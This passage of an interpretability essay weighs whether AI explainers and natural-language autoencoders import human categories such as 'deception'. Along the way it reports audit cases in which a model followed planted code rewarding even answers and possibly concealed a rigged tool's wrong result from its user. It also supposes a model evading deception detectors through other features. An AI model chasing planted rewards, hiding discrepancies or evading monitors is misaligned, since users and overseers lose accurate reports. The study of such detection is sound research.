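AI researchers have developed similar ideas, partly because they want to know whether an AI system will understand human concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) assumed that two models of the same reality should resemble that reality, and therefore each other. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a subway map and a street map both resemble a city but leave out different things. A stronger argument has to show that predictors need the same summary.

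Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, argued that they often do. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system.
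- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth proposed testing the first two claims with detailed physical simulations, checking whether the information that reaches distant parts of the simulation is simple and whether people recognize it. To test convergence, researchers would train a system in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the system. A later review, *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), separated the claim that different systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. The description could therefore be wrong without refuting the broader claim.

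Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, went on to prove when one agent's concept must carry over to another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of a tank of gas. Their predictions are identical, but they may explain the observations with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. This condition is called mediation, and for a latent Λ it means that

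P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Once someone knows Λ, in other words, learning X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂. A second condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ. Temperature approximately satisfies both conditions. Either part of the gas reveals it, and for someone who knows it, the molecules in one part carry almost no further information about those in the other.

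Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. They prove that Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, it is something that X₁ and X₂ share, and everything they share has to pass through Bob's latent. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee because the rules allow Bob to use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so hers has to be recoverable from each of them alone.

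The result also holds when the conditions are only nearly met. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Knowing the second result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, mostly because some coins are nearly fair. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often, compared with one bit for a blind guess.

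Applied to text, the theorem covers some categories better than others. Either half of a long document shows which language it is in, so any model that fully accounts for the connections between the halves must contain that information. But a lie may occupy a single sentence, and the half without that sentence may contain no trace of it. For documents divided this way, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a second model will have anything corresponding to "this author is lying". Wentworth and Lorell also point out that some systems have no natural latent.

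Even where the guarantee holds, it is too weak to support the view. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he has stored a long list of facts about molecules, and Alice could calculate the temperature from them. But Bob need not have a concept of temperature or use it in his predictions. Likewise, an interpreting model might correctly extract a category from a target's activations even though the target never uses that category to group anything.

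### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose more broadly that existing networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks gradually recover what casts them.

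The claim concerns which inputs a network treats as similar. If f(x) is the list of numbers that a network computes for input x, the similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their lists:

K(x₁, x₂) = ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩

Two networks align to the extent that they agree about which inputs are close together, which comes close to putting Quine's sense of similarity into numbers. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect more agreement as networks grow. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to do more strongly.

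They also describe an idealized world in which the convergence would be exact. The world is a sequence of separate events, and every event has exactly one picture and one description. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. With enough data, its similarities come to match, apart from a constant, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

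PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

If two events each occur in 1% of time windows, they would occur together by chance in 0.01%. If they occur together in 0.1%, ten times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 10, or about 2.3. Pictures and descriptions in this world match one to one, so they have the same PMI, and a network trained on either one learns the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found something like this with colors. They calculated a layout of colors from how often colors occur together in images. It was roughly the same as the layout learned from text, and both resembled human color perception.

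Real descriptions omit most of what is in a picture, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech," have no corresponding picture. Huh and colleagues, who give that example, therefore suggest a more modest version of their hypothesis, in which the information shared by two kinds of input and the capacity of each model limit how far the representations can agree. They also expect less convergence among systems built for one narrow task, which can use shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

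It remains unclear what the networks would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus about this, and adds that measured similarity depends on the input data as well as on the networks. K also doesn't identify which directions are features, since a researcher could rotate every activation of a network in the same way and leave K unchanged. Two models could therefore have identical similarities between fraud stories, and that match would not settle whether "fraud" or "deception" is the right label for any direction.

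### Explanatory optimism and the copied interpreter

A well-known argument for scientific realism holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it to neural networks. Networks make accurate predictions about cases outside their training data, which would be an astonishing coincidence if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They suggest that the same reasoning could also explain the Platonic hypothesis. The argument gives good reason to think that networks capture some real structure. It doesn't show that they all divide it up the same way, and a network that predicts text well may have captured only the structure of text.

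Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts a machine uses from those people understand, and note that the machine may use some that people don't yet understand. People could learn some of these with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for those that affect the machine's behavior but that people could never understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts matter little. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behavior of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some class of explanatory complexity; in its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability, but they offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave the complexity class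 for others to define. The conjecture does not justify borrowing categories, because an interpreter may have to learn new ones even if it is true.

This is a possible reason to use a copy of the target as the interpreter. A person may lack some of the target's concepts, and so may GPT-4 when it labels a feature of Llama, but an exact copy starts with all of them. The verbalizer in an NLA starts as such a copy. If the target has a category halfway between fraud and clerical error, so does the verbalizer, whereas a human reader would probably interpret that category as one or the other.

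The untrained copies in the NLA experiments shared the target's categories but could not describe them, and the training that fixed this also altered the copies. Even a close match between copy and target doesn't help a human reader unless the words in the description mean the same thing to that reader. The argument therefore supports using a copy to detect the target's distinctions more than using it to translate them. The copy would also share any confusion in the target's categories.

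### More than one real classification

John Dupré accepts that nature contains real groupings but denies that there is one right set, a position he calls promiscuous realism. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family because of how the plants are built and related, while a cook groups onions with leeks and carrots. Both classifications reflect real similarities, and which one is better depends on what someone wants to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes how biologists disagree about the criteria for assigning organisms to species.

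One reader made a similar point in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, distinguishing the claim that useful abstractions exist from the much stronger claim that they are unique. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge in case of trouble, but that can't have been its purpose, because the navigators sometimes used an island that didn't exist. "Refuge" is a real category, and sailors do need refuges, but the anthropologists had brought that category to the navigators' practice themselves.

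Dupré's pluralism therefore raises a serious problem for automated labeling, even if every category in an explainer's vocabulary is a natural kind. The explainer could choose a real category that the target doesn't use. For example, a model trained to predict legal filings might group texts by the procedure they trigger, while a general-purpose explainer would still label the group "fraud".

In the same comments, Wentworth answered a related worry by arguing that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. Someone from a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two people who both have the concept can't have versions of it that differ only slightly. This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. It would also mean that an explainer that gets close to the target's category has found it. But Wentworth allowed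 that some people use finer-grained categories than others, and "deception" and "fraud" could easily differ in that way.

Wentworth also observed that when people first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells, they learned a new fact about trees rather than deciding that trees had been something else all along. This is a good reply to Feyerabend's claim that changing a theory changes the meanings of observation words, at least for things that people can keep pointing to.

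### Kinds that change when people name them

Ian Hacking studied how classifying people can change them, which doesn't happen with things like quarks. As psychiatrists diagnosed more patients with multiple personality disorder, patients learned what the diagnosis involved, and some came to fit it better. Psychiatrists then revised their descriptions of the disorder. Hacking called this a looping effect.

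Labeling a feature of a finished network, such as feature 5231 in GPT-2, does not change the network, just as describing a quark does not change the quark. Labels may affect later networks, however, because their training text can include what people and models have written about earlier ones. The effect would be more direct if a developer trained a model to keep its "deception" features inactive. The model might then continue to deceive using other features, in which case a label that was accurate when the explainer wrote it would become misleading.

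Looping can also make a category worth learning. One of Wentworth's readers suggested that an unnatural abstraction becomes natural if influential agents use it, because others then need it to predict what happens, and Wentworth agreed. For example, American law once gave landowners control of all the air above their land, but this changed after the invention of the airplane. Anyone predicting what a landowner could forbid then had to use the new boundary, even though the land itself was the same. Different systems could thus converge on a category that began as a human decision.

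### Shared text as a rival explanation

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement could come from shared human conventions. One of Wentworth's readers argued that a system that has to predict the English captions of pictures will learn to sort the pictures by English categories. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often design AI systems to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

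This matters more for some categories than for others. Another reader argued that a system can recover a human concept from the world only if the concept depends mainly on the thing it describes, and not on human culture or evolution. "Tree" more plausibly meets this condition than "justice", and "deception" seems to lie between them. Misleading another creature is a strategy with real effects, but whether a polite omission counts as deception depends partly on custom.

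A shared convention may still be enough for an accurate label. If GPT-2 and its explainer both learned from people to classify certain stories as deception, the label describes GPT-2's category correctly, even if the grouping is arbitrary. The problem arises when someone uses the label to predict something outside the text both models learned from, such as whether a model is misleading its user. A natural kind would support that prediction because the same causes would operate in the stories and in the model's behavior, but a convention for describing stories might not.

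### What each version predicts

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd's clusters | A feature with a correct label also responds to related properties that nobody used in writing the label | The feature responds only to certain words or to one type of text |
| Natural abstraction | Systems of different designs, trained in the same simulated world, all learn its known abstractions | Equally good predictors that work without them |
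| Platonic representation | Networks agree more about similarity as they grow, even between images and text, up to the limit of shared information | Agreement that stops growing well below that limit |
| Weak explanatory optimism | People can understand most of a network's behavior from explanations much shorter than the network | Explanations that must grow in step with the network or with the number of inputs |
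| Copied interpreter | A copy of the target describes its activations better than an equally capable outside model with the same extra training | No difference, or an advantage for the outside model |
| Dupré's pluralism | Networks trained for different purposes use different categories, each of which supports good predictions | The same categories whatever the purpose |
| Shared conventions | Agreement falls when networks learn from writing with different conventions about the same things | Equal agreement without a common body of writing |

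We would expect GPT-4 and Llama to agree whether their categories are natural or merely shared conventions, so their agreement cannot show which explanation is right. A better experiment would keep the subject matter the same and change the writing, for example by training one network on text from a legal tradition that distinguishes fraud from honest error differently. A small test of this kind has already been done for colors, using images that contained no words, and the result favors real structure. Lies can't be photographed as colors can, so for the categories that matter most in an audit, the evidence has to come from how a network behaves when researchers change its inputs or activations.

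## The view that tests can correct borrowed concepts

The astronomers who took Uranus for a comet tried for months to fit its motion to a comet's orbit, without success. They discovered that they had started with the wrong category because the predictions it led to failed.

This suggests a more hopeful view of automated interpretation than Hanson's or Kuhn's, and it doesn't require capable systems to share natural categories. An explainer may well describe a target model in borrowed terms, but that does lasting harm only if no result could show that the terms don't fit. On this view, a finding should be judged by whether the evidence could have contradicted the interpreting model.

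### Seeing against one's beliefs

*Observation Reconsidered* (Fodor, 1984) argues that observers can get unwelcome evidence even though perception is a form of inference. Its main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in forks. On the usual explanation, the visual system treats the figures as corners of solid objects and infers that the line that seems farther away is longer. But people who have measured the lines still see them as unequal, because their visual system uses some assumptions about the world but has no access to other things they know, including that the lines are equal.

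Fodor called such a process encapsulated. Someone who knows English grammar can hear that a sentence contains the word "the", but has to infer that the speaker intends to deceive John, and that inference may draw on anything the listener knows. According to Fodor, this separation of perception from background knowledge allows scientists to see that a prediction of their favorite theory has failed. Hanson had objected that scientific controversy is hard to explain if all observers see the same things. Fodor replied that controversy is unsurprising, since evidence never proves a theory, and that scientists' frequent agreement is what needs explaining.

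In *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, Churchland (1988) answered that assumptions built into everyone would produce "universal dogmatism", not neutrality. Training can also change some of these assumptions. For example, people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt in about a week, and are briefly disoriented again when they take the lenses off.

Churchland also imagined a community that learns from childhood to feel heat as the pressure of a fluid called caloric. If its members put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, they feel a different pressure in each hand. Knowing the cause doesn't remove the illusion. By Fodor's reasoning, a philosopher there could conclude that people perceive caloric pressure independently of theory, although caloric doesn't exist.

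The fable shows that a perception can resist belief and still be theory-laden. *Is perception informationally encapsulated?* (2001) argues that observation draws on higher-level knowledge but that perception also contains a substantial amount of theory-neutral information. Fodor's point about failed predictions doesn't require full neutrality. For example, a drill can go on heating a cannon for as long as someone turns it, even if everyone watching believes that heat is a fluid called caloric. That is hard to explain if the metal holds a limited amount of the fluid.

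In automated labeling, the recording of activity corresponds to Fodor's encapsulated perception. A program records how active a feature is on each token, and opinions about deception don't affect the numbers. The explainer then interprets the numbers using everything it has learned. A verbalizer doesn't separate recording from interpretation, because it goes from activation to words in one step.

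### Checking an instrument that nobody can explain

*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) argues that philosophers had paid too much attention to perception. Lead melts at about 327°C, but nobody observes that number. Researchers take many thermometer readings, which differ slightly because of impurities, timing and other disturbances, and estimate the melting point from their average. Bogen and Woodward call the readings data and the melting point a phenomenon. Data are specific to a particular experiment, but different procedures should be able to detect the same phenomenon. If only one very specialized procedure detects an effect, they suspect that the procedure created it.

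The record that feature 5231 was active on a certain sentence is data in this sense. If GPT-2 has a category for deception, that would be a phenomenon. A high score from one explainer and one scorer is evidence for that phenomenon from a single procedure.

Bogen and Woodward also argue that researchers can test whether an instrument is reliable without explaining how it works. In the 1920s, physicists in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about whether elements such as carbon emit protons when alpha particles hit them. Observers in both cities used microscopes to count faint flashes on a screen. The Cambridge group then found that the Vienna observers kept reporting the flashes typical of protons when the supposed source was fully shielded. The group could conclude that the Vienna counts were unreliable without a theory of human vision.

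Researchers can test GPT-4 by removing whatever it is supposed to detect and checking whether GPT-4 still reports it. This test, often called a blank control, partly answers the worry that GPT-4 is a poor instrument because nobody can explain why it writes "deception" and not "fraud". The test can expose an unreliable interpreter, but passing it doesn't show that the interpreter chose the right word.

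*Making contact with observations* disputes the philosophical distinction itself, arguing that theories do predict data once researchers add suitable auxiliary assumptions, as Duhem had said. The objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine the Vienna test. That test needed one such assumption, that the shield stopped the particles, and the physicists could check it without counting flashes.

### Interfering and comparing

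In *Microscopes*, Hacking advises, "Don't just peer: interfere". A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell, and sees the needle enter and the fluid come out, has better reason to believe that part exists than someone who only looks. Hacking thinks that using a microscope requires very little theory, and that the theory it does require is "entirely independent of the cells or crystals being studied". When physicists reversed their explanation of how one kind of microscope formed images, people still trusted its pictures of molecules.

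Hacking's other argument relies on agreement between different kinds of instrument. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Richard Skaer, the biologist who taught Hacking, expected to prove that the microscope had produced them. He mounted slices of platelets on a tiny grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again, and photographed them with both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in both sets of photographs, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes. The two instruments rely on almost unrelated physics, so it would have been an extraordinary coincidence if both had produced the same false pattern.

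The grid also lets people check a microscope against a structure they already know. Manufacturers draw the grid and its letters large, then shrink them photographically, so a microscope that shows the right letters is showing that structure accurately. Researchers check verbalizers in the same way, using models they have trained to hide a secret word or motive.

But Hacking points out that two microscopes could show the dense bodies were there without anyone knowing what they were. Biochemists still had to find that out. Similarly, two methods might agree that a target model treats certain passages alike without giving any reason to call the common element deception.

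### Improving thermometers without a true one

Researchers can build a model with a secret word, but nobody knows in advance which categories GPT-2 uses. Early students of heat had a comparable problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to measure its temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed, even if they all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26.

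Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, has studied how physicists got out of this circle. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) summarizes the role of Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter of the 1840s. Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied details that shouldn't matter, without trying to prove which substance expanded evenly. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other, even when he filled them with air of different densities.

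The result counted against mercury but didn't show that air was right. As Mapping Ignorance explains, Regnault could always have varied something else, and at some point physicists had to judge the agreement good enough to build on. In an episode of The HPS Podcast, Chang calls the general pattern "epistemic iteration". Inquirers start from an imperfect position and use what they find to correct it.

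Regnault's test applies fairly directly to labeling. If an explainer gives a feature very different labels when it sees different samples of the feature's activity or a slightly different prompt, the labels depend on something besides the feature. Consistent labels can still be wrong, because a perfectly consistent explainer could take every label from the wrong vocabulary.

Agreement between different methods gives better protection, though people can give it too much weight. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of furnaces from how much pieces of clay shrank. Critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang judges that each of these other methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement was still some evidence, because methods that rely on different physical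 processes, such as clay shrinking and metal cooling, are likely to go wrong for different reasons.

### The independence condition

All of these cases require the assumptions behind an observation to be independent of the claim it tests. Optics, for example, doesn't depend on theories about platelets. The Vienna observers violated this condition, since they continued to see signs of protons when there was no source to produce them. Independence doesn't require an observer without concepts, so this view is compatible with nearly everything Hanson said about seeing.

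A simple calculation shows how much independence is worth. Suppose a method detects a property in 80% of the cases where it is present and wrongly reports it in 10% of the cases where it is absent. A positive report multiplies the odds that the property is present by

P(report | present) / P(report | absent) = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

If a second, equally good method also reports the property, and the two err independently, the odds rise by a factor of 8 × 8 = 64. If the second method succeeds and fails in exactly the same cases as the first, the factor remains 8. Most pairs of interpreting models probably fall between these extremes, and their agreement alone doesn't show how independent their errors are.

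An explainer's labels can be checked against evidence that is partly independent of them, because the target model and the SAE produce the activity without any label. But testing a label only on text that resembles the snippets it came from may still favor the label. A fairer test would include passages where the label and a specific rival predict different activity. For example, if a feature represents deception rather than fraud, it should be active when a child falsely denies having eaten a cake. Researchers could also run a control by giving the explainer random snippets with random marks and counting how often it still describes a pattern.

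A scorer should be trained differently from the explainer, since two models with similar training may read a vague label in the same convenient way. Its predictions should also depend on the label, which researchers can check by giving the scorer another feature's label. If the predictions are about as good as before, they come from the scorer's own guesses about which words stand out, and the score is not evidence for the label.

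Verbalizers are harder to check. An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor have the same origin and early training, so they could share a misleading way of describing things. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information from one to the other, but it is much weaker evidence that each sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims from descriptions. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Deleting false claims also did more harm when they were related to the text's subject. A related false claim might, for example, name a particular Korean chronicle when the passage only concerned Korean historical records.

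Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. Recurring claims about the text were more likely to be true. But every description comes from the same verbalizer, so the descriptions can share an error, as mercury thermometers made from the same glass can. Repetition should help filter out random errors, but an error that comes from the verbalizer's vocabulary could recur at every token.

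An independent check has to use something the verbalizer doesn't control, such as the target's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions at the end of that line. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference between the two to the target's own activation. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change.

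This test is interference in Hacking's sense, and its result could have contradicted the description. The result is good evidence that the words about reward matched something that affected the choice. However, the original behavior changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### English prompts and Russian answers

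Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 provides perhaps the best example of an NLA description that led to an independent test. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. References to Russian appeared before the prompt reached the word "vodka", which might otherwise have explained them. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

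Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, each of which ended in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. From this, the researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt that someone had translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found training data of exactly this kind.

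Some of the checks were more independent of the verbalizer than others. Counting languages in the descriptions shows that the verbalizer wasn't mentioning foreign languages at random, but the counts still come from the verbalizer. The champagne test measures the target's behavior, but it rules out only one explanation, that the model needed "vodka" to switch. The training data are the strongest check, since they existed before anyone ran the NLA and no interpreting model wrote the flaw into them. The guess was also specific enough that a search could easily have found nothing. To establish that the flawed examples caused the behavior, researchers would have to retrain the model without them.

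Even so, the discovery doesn't confirm that the description uses the right category. Training on these examples favored detecting English text translated from Russian, but it didn't particularly favor forming a belief about the user's native language. The descriptions "this text is a translation from Russian" and "this user is a native Russian speaker" both predict the Russian answers and would have led researchers to the same data. The second sounds more like something a person would think about another person, so it might be an imported category. Testing the two would be fairly easy. A fluent English translation of a Russian text should trigger the switch if the first description is right, and English written by a Russian speaker with typical mistakes should trigger it if the second is right.

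The case also shows an advantage of descriptions generated without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an activation oracle asked whether the user was Russian could make a plausible guess based on the question. The NLA received no hint of this kind, so its output was independent of the researchers' hypothesis, though not of the verbalizer's tendencies.

### The rigged tool

Where the tool returned 492 instead of 491, the NLA descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly each SAE feature influenced an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result, but it had less influence on the final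 answer.

This check is independent in the ways that matter most for the arithmetic. An attribution graph doesn't use the verbalizer, the reconstructor or Opus 4.5's summaries, and it could have shown that the model did the sum only after seeing the tool's result. Both methods still read the same target's activations, and someone had to name the SAE features. But anyone can easily check the name "ends in 91" by looking at the numbers on which the feature is active.

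The graph provides no such support for the conclusion that the model was registering a discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. That conclusion rests on where deception appeared in the verbalizer's descriptions, and it assumes that any earlier plan would have shown up in them too. Finished NLAs leave at least a fifth of the variation in activations unexplained, so the absence of a word from a description is weak evidence that the model had no such plan.

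Changing the setup could test the inference. The model's instructions said that the user could not see the tool's output. If Opus 4.6 was hiding the mismatch, it should mention it more often when told that the user can see the output. An increase wouldn't be conclusive, since an honest model might also explain a mismatch that the user is about to notice. But if the model behaved the same way in both conditions, it would be hard to describe it as hiding anything.

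### Cases that worked

The developers of NLAs chose both cases to introduce the method, and they published selected excerpts from the descriptions. The case studies don't include a count of the hypotheses suggested by NLA descriptions that later checks refuted. If researchers followed up twenty such suggestions, they could publish the same two cases whether two or all twenty were correct. False claims are common in NLA descriptions, so checks presumably refuted some of the hypotheses.

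Reading for themes makes this harder to judge, because a reader who knows how a conversation ended can pick out the theme that fits. In another published case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its own working repeatedly led to 24. The researchers suspected that the model had memorized problems with wrong answers before they ran the NLA. They knew what to look for in the descriptions, so the case is weaker evidence than the Russian one.

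Selection also favors the claims that are easiest to check. Researchers can search training data for mismatched languages and trace a number through a calculation, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model means to deceive. Success with languages and sums is therefore little evidence that descriptions of motives are accurate. In a fairer test, one group of researchers would mix odd behaviors whose causes it already knows with ordinary conversations as controls. A second group, given only the NLA descriptions, would write down its explanations before seeing any other evidence, and the first group would count how many were right.

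## Do findings change when the interpreting model changes?

If a finding contains a category imported from the interpreter, it may change when a different interpreter studies the same target model. Researchers have run at least two experiments of this kind. One compared the scores of labels from two explainers. The other trained several verbalizers on the same target, each starting from different summaries.

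### Two explainers under one scorer

The first experiment is part of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, in which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied how stable label scores are. Their target models were Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about fifty times larger. They aimed for roughly 250 SAE features per experiment and varied one part of the labeling procedure at a time:

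- Corpus: the passages came from the Pile (the mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (other web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- Random draw: in each of five draws, they picked ten passages from the hundred on which a feature was most active.
- Explainer: either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label, from the same ten passages.
- Paraphrase: Gemini Flash reworded each label three times without changing its meaning.

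Gemini Flash then scored every label, including its own, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth method called purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the labeled concept, and the score is high if the passages with the strongest activity are the ones that express it.

To measure whether features keep their scores when something else changes, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

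ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance in scores between different features, and σ²_within is the variance in a single feature's scores across conditions. If a new explainer changed no scores, the ICC would be 1. If it changed a feature's score about as much as scores differ between features, the ICC would be 0.5. When the ICC is near 0, we can learn almost nothing about a feature from its score, and estimates of the ICC can be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues call 0.75 or more good and anything under 0.5 poor. The table gives their results for Pythia first and Apertus second.

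| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |

Detection scores stayed fairly stable when the explainer changed, but simulation scores were much less stable. Fuzzing scores were unstable too, though the explainer probably wasn't the cause, because they were also unstable when only the wording of the label changed.

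The random draw mattered more than the explainer for every score except fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues also split up the variation caused by these four choices and the SAE's design. The explainer accounted for 5% to 11% of that variation, depending on the score and the model. The draw accounted for about half of it in simulation scores and over 60% in purity.

Part of the draw effect looks like an artifact. Averages over 150 or more features should hardly differ between random draws, yet Pythia's average simulation score was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. The five draws also came out in the same order on Apertus, a different model with its own features. The draws must have had something in common across the two models, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of passages. A shift that affects all features alike lowers the ICC without changing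 which features do best. But the rankings changed too, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than chance would predict. Sampling therefore mattered more than the explainer, though the ICC may exaggerate the gap.

Even when the ICC is high, changing the interpreting model can change which features rank highest, which matters to someone choosing features to study. When GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini Flash on Pythia, the two top tens for detection shared only one feature, calculated from the overlap that van der Ben and colleagues report. Many features probably had almost the same detection score, so small changes reordered them.

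The experiment also gives a rough check on whether a model scores its own labels too highly. Gemini Flash did the scoring, and the average scores for its labels and GPT-4o mini's differed by less than 0.04, with GPT-4o mini's labels ahead in five of the eight comparisons. This suggests that Gemini Flash's scores aren't strongly biased toward its own phrasing, though GPT-4o mini tends to write longer labels, which may have raised their scores.

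These results all come from two explainers and one scorer. Both explainers are small commercial models of similar ability, probably trained on much of the same text. Two models with less in common might have disagreed more.

### Stable scores and unstable labels

The study measured scores, which can stay the same even when the explainers use different categories. If one explainer wrote "deception" wherever the other wrote "fraud", the ICC could still be 1.

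Van der Ben and colleagues roughly compared the labels themselves. They used a small language model to turn each label into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. On Pythia, the average similarity was 0.85 between labels from different explainers and 0.89 between labels from different draws. Changing the explainer therefore affected the wording more than changing the draw did, but it affected most of the scores less.

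This measure is too coarse to detect an imported category. Gemini Flash labeled one Apertus feature as headings and titles when given passages from the Pile, physical properties of objects when given C4, attributions of statements when given Wikipedia, and assembly code when given GitHub. These four labels have almost nothing in common, but their average similarity was 0.84. A similarity of 0.85 between explainers could therefore hide almost any disagreement.

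The same four labels all scored well in simulation (0.68 to 0.82), each on the corpus it came from. Van der Ben and colleagues treat them as different descriptions of one underlying feature, but they could equally describe whatever each corpus happened to contain. In either case, the passages influenced the label more than any fixed tendency of the explainer did.

Changing the corpus sometimes reveals a broader category. Gemini Flash labeled a Pythia feature as bacteria and disease on three corpora and as computer viruses on the fourth, which suggests that Pythia has a single category for both kinds of infection. An explainer given only medical text could not have found this category.

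Scores can also vary when the label barely changes. For another Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The variation must therefore have come from the passages used for scoring.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for anyone who reports such scores. Researchers repeat the labeling and scoring with one factor changed, by default the random draw, because changing it takes few resources and often has the largest effect. They should distrust the scores if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the sets of top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. They should also report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the exact version of the explainer. Like Regnault's test of thermometers, the check measures only consistency, and van der Ben and colleagues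 acknowledge that passing it doesn't show that the scores are valid.

### Giving a verbalizer a different start

Unlike GPT-4o mini, whose habits are fixed before it is given a feature, an NLA's verbalizer keeps learning from the target's activations. This training could remove categories that the verbalizer learned from Claude's summaries at the warm start. In 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by training several NLAs with Anthropic's published code and changing only what Claude wrote in the summaries.

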